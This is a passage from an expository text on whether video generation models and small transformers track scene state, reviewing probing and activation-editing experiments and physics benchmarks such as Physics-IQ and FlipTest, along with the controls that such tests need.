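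Brodjian and colleagues studied small transformers rather than diffusion models, and could check the networks' predictions after every edit. The transformers had about 25 million weights and were trained to predict the next move in Othello or the next frame of Rayworld, the toy world of moving discs mentioned earlier. Rayworld's two discs move at constant speed in front of an observer, who sees only a row of brightness values, one for each ray of sight. The researchers varied the rules of Othello and the number of rays, then tested whether they could read the true state of the game or world inside the network and whether they could edit it there.

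In Othello, as in the earlier experiment with Othello-GPT, an edit flipped one piece and should have produced the moves that were legal on the altered board. In Rayworld, an edit moved one disc, which should have appeared in its new place in the next frame. The researchers scored each edit with an index,

(d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

where d_old is the prediction's distance from the correct outcome without the edit and d_new is its distance from the correct outcome with it. The index runs from −1, for an edit with no effect, to +1, for a perfect one. They counted an edit as successful if it reached +0.4 and also made the prediction as a whole clearly more accurate.

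They tried three ways of editing. The simplest made the smallest change to the activations z that would bring a linear probe's reading from ŝ to the target s*:

z* = z + W⁺(s* − ŝ)

Here W holds the probe's weights, and its pseudoinverse, W⁺, turns a change in the reading into a change in the activations. Another method adjusted the activations in many small steps until a slightly larger probe gave the desired reading. For the last method, the researchers trained an "inverse map" instead of a probe, to predict the activations from the true state. They then replaced the network's activations at one layer with the map's prediction for the edited state.

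| Environment | Linear probe's score (1 is perfect) | Smallest change | Small steps | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, easier placement rule | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, easier placement, pieces never flip | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, pieces never flip | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
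| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays, discs sometimes vanish | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

A probe could read the state in every variant, but its accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the state could be edited. Some of the middling Othello scores varied a lot between training runs. The extreme case is Othello with the standard placement rule and no flipping, where each square always ends up with the same colour. A probe can therefore give a piece's colour just from knowing that its square is occupied, and it scored perfectly even on an untrained network. No edit worked, because the network never needed to represent a piece's colour separately from its square.

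The untrained networks also matter for interpreting the video results. With 128 rays, a linear probe scored 0.305 on Rayworld's raw frames, 0.738 on the activations of an untrained network and 0.872 on those of the trained one. Most of the improvement over the raw frames came from passing them through an untrained network. The autoencoder's code is a kind of raw input, so the rise from 50 to 81.27 per cent in WAN doesn't by itself show how much training contributed. Repeating the test on WAN with random weights would show this. Plausibility is probably harder to extract without training than a disc's position, but the effect in Rayworld was large enough to make the control worth running.

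Editing with the linear probe failed in Rayworld. After the smallest change, the probe read exactly the new position, but the disc did not move in the predicted frame. This is the case of h₂, a number that a probe can read but that the later layers ignore, or nearly so. The inverse map did move the disc in every variant, so there were activations that would produce the right frame, but the probe had not found the directions that led to them.

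The results also depended on how the researchers described the state. With 5 rays, they replaced each disc's coordinates with categories based on which rays it covered. Both probe-based methods now worked on the same trained network, with scores of +0.51 and +0.60. The network apparently represented how the discs would look to the observer more than where they were in the world.

Brodjian and colleagues found further support for this by decoding the activations layer by layer. A rough version of the next frame appeared about a third of the way through the network, and later layers refined it. They suggest that the network shifts its recent frames along and cleans up the result, without computing the discs' positions in space. The inverse map works because it writes an approximation of this half-finished frame. In standard Othello, the network instead builds a representation of the whole board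 in its middle layers, and its last layers then compute the legal moves with hardly any further use of the game's history. In both cases the network seems to keep what its predictions require, which the researchers relate to the causal state.

### Having a model and using it

The inverse map's success in Rayworld therefore supports two conclusions, depending on what counts as having a model. The network can use a description of where the discs are once researchers have translated it into activations with the inverse map. That counts as a usable model for someone who asks only whether a simulator's state can control the output. But the network may never have represented those positions itself, and someone who asks what it computes from its own input will say that it has a model of the view, not of the space behind it.

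A sceptic might call a model of the view a shortcut, and in Rayworld it is. The discs never collide or change speed, so shifting the last few frames is nearly enough to predict the next one. The shortcut is still more than copying, because the network has to represent where each disc will appear next and use that to draw the disc. A similar shortcut would fail sooner in ordinary video, where a ball can bounce off something or roll behind a sofa, but a large network might combine it with other methods and use each where it works.

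The experiments on video diffusion models haven't included the edit needed to decide this question for motion. Chen and colleagues edited an image model's layout and checked the picture, but Esmati and colleagues only read a ball's speed from video models. As suggested earlier, researchers could raise the speed that a model represents for a ball and see whether the ball arrives sooner. They would have to make the edit during the first denoising steps, before the later frames show the ball on its original path, and check that its colour, size and surroundings stay the same. If the ball's speed didn't change, they would have to try other descriptions of the motion, such as how far the ball shifts across the picture between frames, before concluding that the network doesn't represent the motion.

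## Does the predicted future depend on the present scene?

Researchers can also test a video model using only its outputs. They give it a first frame, let it generate a continuation, and compare that with what really happens next. If the model uses the scene state, its predictions should usually be right, and they should change when the scene changes in a way that affects what happens next. The method also works on commercial systems whose activations only the company can record.

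### Comparing rollouts with real experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, built a benchmark called Physics-IQ to test claims like the one OpenAI made for Sora. They filmed 66 experiments with solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes. They performed each experiment twice in front of three cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video and generates the next five. If it accepts only a single image, it receives the last frame of those three seconds. For the dominoes, that frame shows the first one tipping but not yet touching the second. Most of the models also receive a description of the scene that doesn't give away the outcome.

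To score a rollout, a program marks the pixels that change noticeably from frame to frame. It collects the marks from the whole clip into a motion map and compares the generated map G with the real map R:

spatial IoU = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|

Spatial IoU ("intersection over union") is 1 if the movement covers exactly the same pixels in both clips and 0 if there is no overlap. Another measure compares the clips frame by frame, so timing also matters. A ball that follows the right path a second late scores 1 on spatial IoU but close to 0 on this measure. A weighted version of spatial IoU includes how much movement occurred at each place, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that passes once. The last measure is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two clips.

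Two real takes of the same experiment don't match exactly either. Their average spatial IoU is only about 0.66, so Motamed and colleagues scaled the combined score to give a second real take 100.

They tested eight versions of six video generators, including Sora, Runway Gen 3 and Stable Video Diffusion, and the best scored 29.5. Some of the shortfall may be due to missing information, because a single frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. But the score can also make a prediction look better than it is. If a model's video shows the whole row of dominoes falling, including those beyond the duck, about half of the movement is in the right place and the spatial IoU is still about 0.5.

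Motamed and colleagues also reported that physical accuracy was unrelated to visual realism. They had only eight data points, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and they could easily have missed a moderate one. Their more cautious conclusion, that realism doesn't imply physical understanding, is safer because it requires only that some realistic videos show incorrect physics.

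### What an audit changed

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark, with two of its creators as advisers, and found that 69 of the 198 prompts were unclear. Some were wrong about what happens in the video, and others left out something a person would need to predict the outcome. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck without indicating its speed, and in the video generated by HunyuanVideo-1.5, the ball stopped. The new prompt includes the ball hitting the duck, which removes the ambiguity but also gives the model part of the answer.

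Other rollouts failed because the model added something to the scene. Given a picture of a duck sitting on a table, the generator Wan 2.2 showed a hand reaching in and touching the duck. The new prompts therefore ask for a fixed camera and a realistic scientific demonstration that contains only the described objects and actions.

Fifty-nine of the reference videos also contained movement unrelated to the physical effect. Some of it came from the apparatus, such as a rotating platform, and some happened by chance, so no model could have predicted it. The researchers marked this movement by hand and removed it from the motion maps.

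Finally, they changed how the scores combine. The original formula added up the model's overlaps from all the experiments, then divided by the total for the second takes. Suppose there are two experiments, and two real takes overlap by 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. A model that does as well as a second take on the more repeatable experiment, and gets nothing for the other, scores 0.9/1.2, or 75 per cent. If it succeeds only on the less repeatable experiment, it scores 25 per cent. The new formula divides the model's overlap in each experiment by the second take's overlap, then averages the results, so the model scores 50 per cent either way.

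The table gives the scores of six models under the original procedure and with all the corrections. Each figure is an average over four complete sets of videos.

| Model | Original procedure | Corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

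Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. It was the only model that did worse with the new prompts, and its score dropped the most when the researchers removed the irrelevant movement, so part of its original lead was unrelated to physics. Better prompts alone raised Sora 2's original score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less.

Such results can also become outdated quickly. Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run with the original prompts in October 2025, but only 12.7 on the same test by April 2026. OpenAI may have changed the system without changing its name, but outsiders can't check.

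When Rädsch and colleagues wrote, the record score on the original benchmark was 62.6. It came from a method that uses a separate latent world model to correct a video generator while it runs, so the score doesn't measure what the generator can do alone.

A model can score 35 points by predicting a third of the experiments perfectly, or by putting roughly the right amount of movement in roughly the right place every time, so these scores are not percentages of experiments predicted correctly. Finding out whether the duck affected the model's prediction requires comparing its rollouts with and without the duck.

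### Veo 3 on tasks it was not trained for

A model that often gets the physics wrong might still work out what should happen in some scenes. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in Veo 3, a video generator from their employer, Google DeepMind. They gave it a picture and an instruction, and checked whether the resulting video solved the task. They tried 62 tasks 12 times each and judged the results themselves, then measured seven tasks more systematically. They analysed 18,384 videos in total. The table gives some of the results from the 62 tasks.

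| Task | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A mirrored ball rolls through a room and reflects it the right way up | 12 |
| A glass ball rolls through a room, and the view through it is upside down | 11 |
| A hand lets go of a rock in water | 10 |
| A hand lets go of a bottle cap in water | 7 |
| Objects fall on Earth | 6 |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
| A hand fits three pieces into holes of matching shape | 3 |
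| A mouse finds its way through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Someone uses a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium | 11 |
| The same, without anything passing through the glass | 1 |

Veo 3 inverted the room in one ball but not in the other, which is good evidence of more than a general tendency to distort reflections. The walnut is evidence in the other direction, because the model nearly always showed the right kind of action but usually failed to account for the solid wall that makes the task difficult.

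In the measured tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues often gave Veo 3 ten attempts and counted a success if any of them was right. It solved 78 per cent of mazes on a 5 by 5 grid, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, which Google had released months earlier. They report that scores generally rose substantially from one attempt to ten.

This way of counting can make a modest ability look much larger. If a model has a probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

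1 − (1 − p)^k

With ten attempts per maze (k = 10), a score of 78 per cent requires an average success rate of only about 14 per cent per attempt if all the mazes are equally hard. If they vary in difficulty, the average must be higher. In another task, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture, and a program checked whether their number was right. Veo 3 scored up to 93 per cent with ten attempts. The pictures had between one and nine animals, so random guessing would be right one time in nine and would score 69 per cent with ten guesses.

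Allowing ten attempts is a fair way to test whether a model can ever produce a solution, which is what Wiedemer and colleagues wanted to know, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict. If a glass either falls or stays on the table, ten random guesses will include the right outcome 99.9 per cent of the time.

The system also included a language model that rewrote the prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved some tasks itself, such as the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture alone. The video generator therefore probably helped solve at least those tasks.

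Veo 3 was shown a pair of pictures that differed in some way and had to change a third picture in the same way. It could handle changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it did worse than the one in three expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic bias towards wrong answers. Its scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the model had to make random patterns symmetrical, it scored 64 percentage points higher with the best prompt than with the worst. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard their scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

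The results count against the view that a video generator can only continue familiar footage. Nobody trained Veo 3 specifically to solve mazes, though outsiders don't know what its training videos contained. But the experiments mostly show that the model can produce a suitable video from a picture and an instruction. Wiedemer and colleagues left physical prediction out of their systematic measurements because other benchmarks already covered it.

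### Why long chains of collisions are hard

Some failures may come from the way diffusion models compute. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated balls bouncing around a box without friction. One set of clips showed five balls. Each collision changes which collisions come next, so a predictor has to work them out in order. The other set showed a single ball, which only hits the walls, and a formula gives its position at any later time without computing the steps in between.

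The models received five frames and generated the rest. To separate errors in the physics from errors that build up over time, the researchers located the balls in a generated frame, simulated the next five frames from there and compared the result with the model's output. An ordinary video diffusion model's error grew with clip length when there were five balls but stayed nearly flat when there was one, so the length of the video couldn't explain the problem. In the five-ball clips, balls passed through each other, merged, split in two or exchanged colours.

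Extra denoising steps give the network more time to compute. When Diaz Chao and colleagues tried between 10 and 200 steps, the results improved up to about 50 but showed no consistent gain after that.

The formula for the ideal denoiser explains why. If the opening frames determine the whole future, only one clean clip x0 is compatible with them. The average over all compatible clips is then that clip:

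E[x0|x, opening frames] = x0

This is true at every noise level, even when x is pure noise. An ideal denoiser must therefore compute the whole chain of collisions the first time it runs, and the later steps only move the sample towards the answer it has already computed. But each run passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. The researchers proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a network of fixed depth can't solve the general problem however many denoising steps it takes.

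A real denoiser only approximates the ideal one, so it could in principle spread the computation over several steps, but the experiment with 200 steps gives no sign of this. Making the network deeper did reduce the error, and by more than making it wider, at least up to about 30 layers. Generating the video in short blocks, each based on the earlier ones, also helped, because the network could then run again for each part of the chain.

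This limit applies to long chains, not to prediction in general. Kang and colleagues' diffusion models continued a ball's motion almost perfectly at speeds within the training range, so the future this kind of network predicts can depend on the opening frames. Predicting what happens to a glass at the edge of a table takes far less calculation than predicting the paths of five colliding balls, so if a model fails with the glass, the seriality gap is probably not the cause.

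### Physics with the numbers written in the picture

*Apple-π* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 mechanics scenes, including falls, collisions and objects on slopes. It makes part of the task easier by labelling the first frame with the relevant quantities, such as the mass of a ball or the angle of a slope. The model must complete tasks in three stages, always by generating a picture or video. In the perception stage, it reproduces the labels and picks out the objects. In the formulation stage, it chooses the right equation from four options and shows where the objects will be at a given time. In the deduction stage, it generates the whole motion.

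ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had the highest average score of five video generators, 0.473 out of 1. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training in reasoning, scored 0.923 for reproducing the labels but only 0.201 for generating the motion and 0.001 for choosing and writing the equation.

The equation score is weak evidence of whether the generator has an internal model of the scene. People can catch a ball without being able to write down a law of motion, and a video generator might represent how a ball moves without being able to write legible algebra. The low motion score is more relevant because it shows that the generator can copy a number from a picture without using it. But few training videos have physical quantities printed next to the objects, so the generator may never have learned that such labels should affect the motion.

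### Two nearly identical frames with opposite futures

All of these tests score one scene at a time, so they can't distinguish a prediction from a habit. A model that makes every glass near the edge of a table fall will be right whenever the glass should fall. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage with minimal pairs, nearly identical starting frames with opposite futures. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube sits at the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one frame and 2.9 centimetres past it in the other, so the cube should stay in the first and fall in the second.

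In their notation, s is the scene state and m(s) is a margin, such as how far the centre of mass extends past the edge. The event happens, written y(s) = 1, if the margin is positive:

y(s) = 1 if m(s) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark, FlipTest, has 300 minimal pairs from 25 tasks. Half come from a physics simulator, and the other half show realistic scenes such as ring toss, billiards and stacked books. The model gets a frame and a prompt that names both possible outcomes, then generates one rollout. Two versions of Google's Gemini classify each rollout by the outcome it shows, even if the motion looks unrealistic. A pair counts as solved only if both versions identify the correct outcome in both rollouts.

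The scoring rule explains how a model can do worse than a coin. Suppose a model makes the cube fall with probability p, whichever of the two frames it receives. It solves the pair only if the cube stays in one rollout and falls in the other, in the right order, so its pair accuracy is

(1 − p) × p

A model that always makes the cube fall (p = 1) gets one frame right and the other wrong every time, so it scores 0. A model that never makes it fall also scores 0. With p = 0.9 the score is 9 per cent, and with p = 0.5 it is 25 per cent, the score for random guessing. Scoring each frame separately would have given all of these models 50 per cent.

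Luo and colleagues tested 11 video models, and none reached 25 per cent on average. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 did best, scoring 31.3 per cent on the realistic scenes and 5.3 per cent on the simulated ones, an average of 18.3. The lowest average was 5.7. Larger and newer models did only slightly better than smaller and older ones, and a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training in reasoning had the same average as the original. The table shows how many pairs had each result. In a "swapped" pair, the model produced both outcomes but gave each to the wrong frame.

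| Model and scenes | Solved | Same outcome twice | Swapped | Unclear, or judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, realistic | 47 | 86 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, simulated | 8 | 100 | 4 | 38 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B, realistic | 14 | 74 | 5 | 57 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B, simulated | 3 | 31 | 1 | 115 |
| All 11 models, realistic | 307 | 912 | 55 | 376 |
| All 11 models, simulated | 60 | 857 | 42 | 691 |

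A model whose predictions don't depend on the difference between the frames should swap pairs about as often as it solves them, because if it predicts one of the two outcomes with probability p, both results have probability p(1 − p). On the simulated scenes, the 11 models together solved 60 pairs and swapped 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the realistic scenes, they solved 307 and swapped 55. The models often missed the relevant difference, but when their predictions for a realistic pair did differ, they usually differed in the right direction. The paper's subtitle, "Video World Models Fail to Learn the World State", is therefore too sweeping for those scenes.

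But many of the realistic pairs don't require fine measurement. The models did best on a task in which a hand holds one cup above another, and the held cup will nest inside the other only if it is smaller. On average, they solved 53 per cent of these pairs. In other tasks, the frames differ in whether a brush carries paint or whether a liquid is coloured. The average was 4.5 per cent for objects at the edge of a table, where the outcome depends on a distance. No model solved any pair with the simulated cube.

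### Does the prediction change only when it should?

A model could solve some pairs because it reacts to any visible change. To test this, Luo and colleagues made groups of four simulated frames, with margins −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ, where δ is a small distance or other quantity. The three steps between neighbouring frames are equally large, but only the middle one crosses the boundary and changes the true outcome. The researchers defined selective sensitivity as

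SS = (share of middle steps on which the prediction changes) − (share of outer steps on which it changes)

A model scores 0 if it never changes its prediction or changes it at random. All 11 video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and none was distinguishable from 0. The researchers gave the same frames to Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text. It changed its answer on 61 per cent of the middle steps and 15 per cent of the outer ones, for a score of +0.46.

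The most detailed test used four tasks, with four scenes in each, and moved each scene across its boundary in 30 steps. A perfect predictor would switch abruptly from one outcome to the other at the boundary (m = 0). In the three video models tested, the event was hardly more common on one side of the boundary than on the other. Even far from the boundary, the models mostly stuck to one outcome for each task. Two vision-language models' answers shifted from one outcome to the other along an S-shaped curve, though the models began to predict the event slightly too early.

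These comparisons show that the frames contain the necessary information. Luo and colleagues confirmed this with a program, built on Gemini 4 Argon, that could write code and measured distances in the image before answering. It solved 93.3 per cent of the realistic pairs and made only three errors on the 480 frames of the detailed test. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions. Most of the difficulty in these tasks is measuring the scene, since the physics is simple once the measurements are right.

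### Reading the scene and drawing the outcome

A video model might correctly predict that the cube will fall but be unable to render the fall. Luo and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the prompt that said the box either stays put or tips over with the true outcome, leaving the rest unchanged. The pair accuracy of Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, and every other model improved too.

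The researchers used one judge for this experiment and two for the original, which slightly raises the new scores. With one judge, the same model's original score on the realistic scenes would have been 34.7 per cent instead of 31.3.

The improvement shows that the model can draw most of these outcomes when the prompt describes them. In the earlier experiment with unusual tools, by contrast, describing the result did not help Sora-2. Drawing may have been the harder part of that test, since a book cracking a walnut is a less familiar sight than a falling box. Even in FlipTest, the model missed about a quarter of the pairs, and it solved only 60.7 per cent of the simulated ones.

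The result doesn't show that the model got better at reading the scene. The two prompts in a pair now differed, so a model that didn't use the position of the cube could still solve the pair by following the text. Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the scene and secondarily at drawing the outcome. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the original prompts offer another explanation. Captions normally describe what happens in a video, so there is little basis for a model to treat "either stays put or tips over" as a question. It might just respond to the words "tips over". Testing a prompt that mentioned neither outcome would show how much of the habit comes from the text.

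### How far to trust FlipTest

Each model generated only one rollout per frame, so results for individual pairs are unreliable. A model that was right 70 per cent of the time on each frame would get both frames of a pair right only 49 per cent of the time, and one rollout per frame isn't enough to tell how close it came to solving a pair it failed. Chance variation doesn't explain why predictions stayed flat across hundreds of frames, since it would average out.

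AI judges add more noise. The two judges gave the same answer for 85.8 per cent of the rollouts, and one agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of a sample of 600. Luo and colleagues argue that such errors affect the middle and outer steps equally. That is roughly true, but the errors also shrink the measured difference between the steps. If a judge reversed 21 per cent of outcomes at random, a true selective sensitivity of +0.46 would appear as about +0.15. No video model reached +0.15, so the noise could hide a weak ability but probably not one as strong as the vision-language model's.

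Only 59 of the 300 frames in the benchmark's "real" half come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic pictures. The researchers assigned the correct outcomes for these when they made them, without observing the events.

Some starting frames are also strange because they show an object at rest where it couldn't stay without support. For example, a simulation can begin with a motionless box whose centre of mass is past the edge of a desk. In an ordinary video, that box would already be tipping unless someone had just let go of it. If a training video does show it motionless, something is probably holding it, and the right prediction is that it stays. Some of the simulated tasks may therefore test how the models handle unfamiliar starting states as well as how they read the scene. But the models also did badly on tasks without this problem, such as a ball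 rolling towards a narrow gap.

Google hasn't fully disclosed how Gemini Omni Flash works, so the highest-scoring model may not be a pure diffusion model. But the group also included open diffusion models such as Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX, and they showed the same pattern.

### Why readable physics might not reach the prediction

These failures seem to conflict with the evidence that Esmati and colleagues could read physical plausibility, positions and speeds from the activations of video diffusion models. Two of the models they probed were smaller relatives of models that failed FlipTest.

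The results differ partly because the two experiments gave the network different information. Esmati and colleagues' probes used complete clips, while in FlipTest the network sees one frame and has to predict what happens next. A person may likewise notice that a falling object looks wrong without being able to say beforehand whether it would fall.

The network may also represent the overhang but not use it. A probe can succeed on a quantity that the later layers do not use, as happened with the discs in Rayworld. A diffusion model probably determines whether the box falls or stays in the first few denoising steps, when it has little information except the first frame and the prompt. If the prompt or a learned tendency makes the box fall when the first frame shows that it should stay, the later steps will still produce a convincing fall, and their activations may contain accurate information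 about how the box falls.

Training does little to correct this habit, because clips in which a centimetre of overhang decides the outcome are too rare to affect the average loss much. Luo and colleagues suggest training on minimal pairs, which would make such small differences matter far more often.

Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right for a particular model. Researchers could train a probe to read the overhang from the activations of a model that fails FlipTest, using the benchmark's frames and only the first few denoising steps. If the probe failed, the model might not be extracting the overhang from the picture. If it succeeded, researchers could change the overhang represented in the activations and see whether the box then fell or stayed.

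## What a test must rule out before it counts as evidence

A test result supports the claim that a video model tracks the scene only if a system that doesn't track it would probably have done worse. Three imagined systems, all trained on the same few million clips of household objects, help show which results meet this condition. Each receives the opening frames of a new clip and generates the rest.

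- The copier finds the training clip that begins most like the new one and plays the rest of it.
- The blender describes clips by features such as shape, position and speed. For each feature, it averages the training clips that match the new frames best, then draws the result.
- The tracker works out the scene state, applies a rule for what happens next and draws the result.

| Test | Copier | Blender | Tracker |
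|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | High, because it plays real footage | High if it draws well | High if it draws well |
| New combination of familiar objects | Shows a familiar combination instead | Right, because it handles each feature separately | Right if it recognises the objects |
| Speed outside the training range | Shows the nearest training speed | Shows a speed inside the range | Right if its rule holds there |
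| Minimal pair | Usually the same outcome twice | Usually the same outcome twice | Right if it measures finely enough |
| Edit that raises the represented speed | Has no speed to raise, so an edit can only switch clips | Changes the speed alone | Changes the speed alone |

Realism scores don't separate the systems at all, and the copier might well come first. New combinations expose the copier but not the blender.

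Testing a model at speeds outside its training range is informative mainly when the model succeeds. An average never lies outside the range of the numbers averaged, so neither the copier nor the blender can produce a ball at five metres per second from clips at one to three. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network that used the 400-entry table of collisions would have an internal model and still go wrong outside the table's range. The failures Kang and colleagues found are therefore better evidence that the models hadn't learned a general law of motion than that they lacked an internal model.

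Minimal pairs distinguish the tracker from the copier and the blender, unless the training set has so many clips near the boundary that the two frames in a pair have different nearest neighbours. Editing the represented speed identifies the copier but not the blender, because the blender represents speed internally and lacks only a good rule for predicting what happens next. A model that passed minimal pairs on scenes unlike its training clips, and also responded correctly to edits, would be hard to explain as either a copier or a blender.

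### Building the copier

Researchers can measure how well copying alone would do by using a nearest-neighbour baseline. For each test clip, they search the training set for the clip with the closest opening, take its continuation as the prediction and score it exactly as they score the model. If the model does no better than this baseline, its result is no evidence of anything beyond copying.

A model that only copies the nearest training clip can still make accurate predictions. Suppose a million training clips each show one ball and differ only in the ball's size and its speed, which ranges from 1 to 4 metres per second. If the clips are spread evenly over 1,000 speeds and 1,000 sizes, the nearest training speed is less than 0.001 metres per second away on average, so near-perfect predictions inside the range wouldn't rule out copying. If the clips vary in six ways instead of two, a million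 clips cover only ten values of each, and the average error in speed rises to 0.075 metres per second. Copying gets harder as scenes get more complicated, which is another form of the counting argument for internal models.

The result also depends on how the researchers measure closeness. Pixel distance poorly reflects differences in a ball's position, so a copier that relies on it is easy to beat. Careful researchers would try several measures and report the copier's best score.

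Brodjian and colleagues used a similar baseline to check that their inverse map hadn't just memorised examples. They wrote in the average activations of the ten training examples whose states were closest to the target. The map did better than this baseline in every version of Rayworld.

All this requires the training data, which outsiders don't have for Sora or Veo 3. Filming new test scenes helps only a little, because a new video of a falling mug may still closely resemble thousands of videos already online.

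### Control tasks for probes

Probes can memorise too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read the part of speech of each word from ELMo, a language network. They made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always have tag 17. Grammar is no help in predicting such tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

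selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest of these probes gained a tenth of a point on the real task and was far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed which of ELMo's layers scored higher. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

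*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags, as the way to judge a probe. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where it misleads. Its method, which uses a prompt to get the tag from the language model itself, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper pointed the other way. Selectivity probably misleads here because it assumes that only the probe can learn random tags. The network under study may help, so low selectivity doesn't show how much the probe learned on its own.

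Video frames rarely recur the way words do, so a video probe needs a different control. Researchers could give every type of object a random "speed", such as 3 for all mugs and 1 for all books, however they move. If a probe learned these labels as easily as real speeds, it might be identifying objects. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control for sequences that shuffles whole series of labels among the examples. In one task, the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the real ones scored at least 99.97 per cent. In a video version, each clip would get another clip's speeds, frame by frame. If balls usually slow down towards the end of a clip, the control score would show how much a probe can gain from that pattern alone.

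Neither control replaces a test on an untrained network. When Brodjian and colleagues used a small nonlinear probe, untrained networks came within 0.03 of the trained networks' scores in every version of Rayworld except the one where discs sometimes vanish. A probe can work out a visible disc's position from the current frame, but the network has to remember where a hidden disc is. Hidden quantities, such as the speed of a ball behind a screen, should therefore make better targets for probes.

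### One rollout is one draw

A video generator gives a distribution of futures, and a single rollout is one draw from it. Let p be the probability that the model makes a cube fall from a given first frame. Researchers can estimate p by the share of n rollouts in which it falls, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 20 rollouts and p = 0.5, the standard error of the estimated proportion is about 0.11. Suppose the cube falls in 70 per cent of rollouts from the frame where it should fall, and in 30 per cent from the frame where it should stay. With 20 rollouts for each frame, the difference of 0.4 is nearly three times its own standard error, so the model is clearly responding to something in the frames. FlipTest uses single rollouts, so it can't show this for a particular pair.

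Using the same starting noise for both frames of a pair would sharpen the comparison, because any difference in outcome must then come from the frames or the prompts. Several rollouts from the same frame also show whether a model's predictions vary when the outcome is uncertain. If a still picture doesn't reveal how fast a ball is rolling, a model that always stops the ball in the same place is overconfident, even if a real ball stopped there.

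### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

A child who knows how to add may still get a sum wrong because she misheard the question. Cognitive scientists call the knowledge "competence" and the behaviour "performance". *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) traces this distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), asking when a machine's odd failures show that it lacks a human capacity and when they are only superficial.

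A model can perform well without the competence being tested, as the copier does, or have that competence and still perform badly. A tracker with a poor renderer, for example, may produce clips in which nobody can tell what happened.

The distinction can also become an excuse, since a defender can always blame a failure on some obstacle. One safeguard is to require the defender to name the obstacle and predict what will happen when researchers remove it without giving away the answer. Jeong and colleagues came close to this when they reweighted the noise levels and Stable Diffusion 3's score on one test rose sharply. Telling a model whether the cube falls, as in FlipTest, doesn't qualify because it gives away the answer.

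### Do histories that lead to the same state get the same future?

A predictor that tracks the state should treat two histories alike if and only if they lead to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into two tests for worlds with finitely many states. The paper applies them to transformers that predict sequences of symbols, not to diffusion models.

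A test must be stricter than counting legal moves, as a variant of the game Connect Four shows. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

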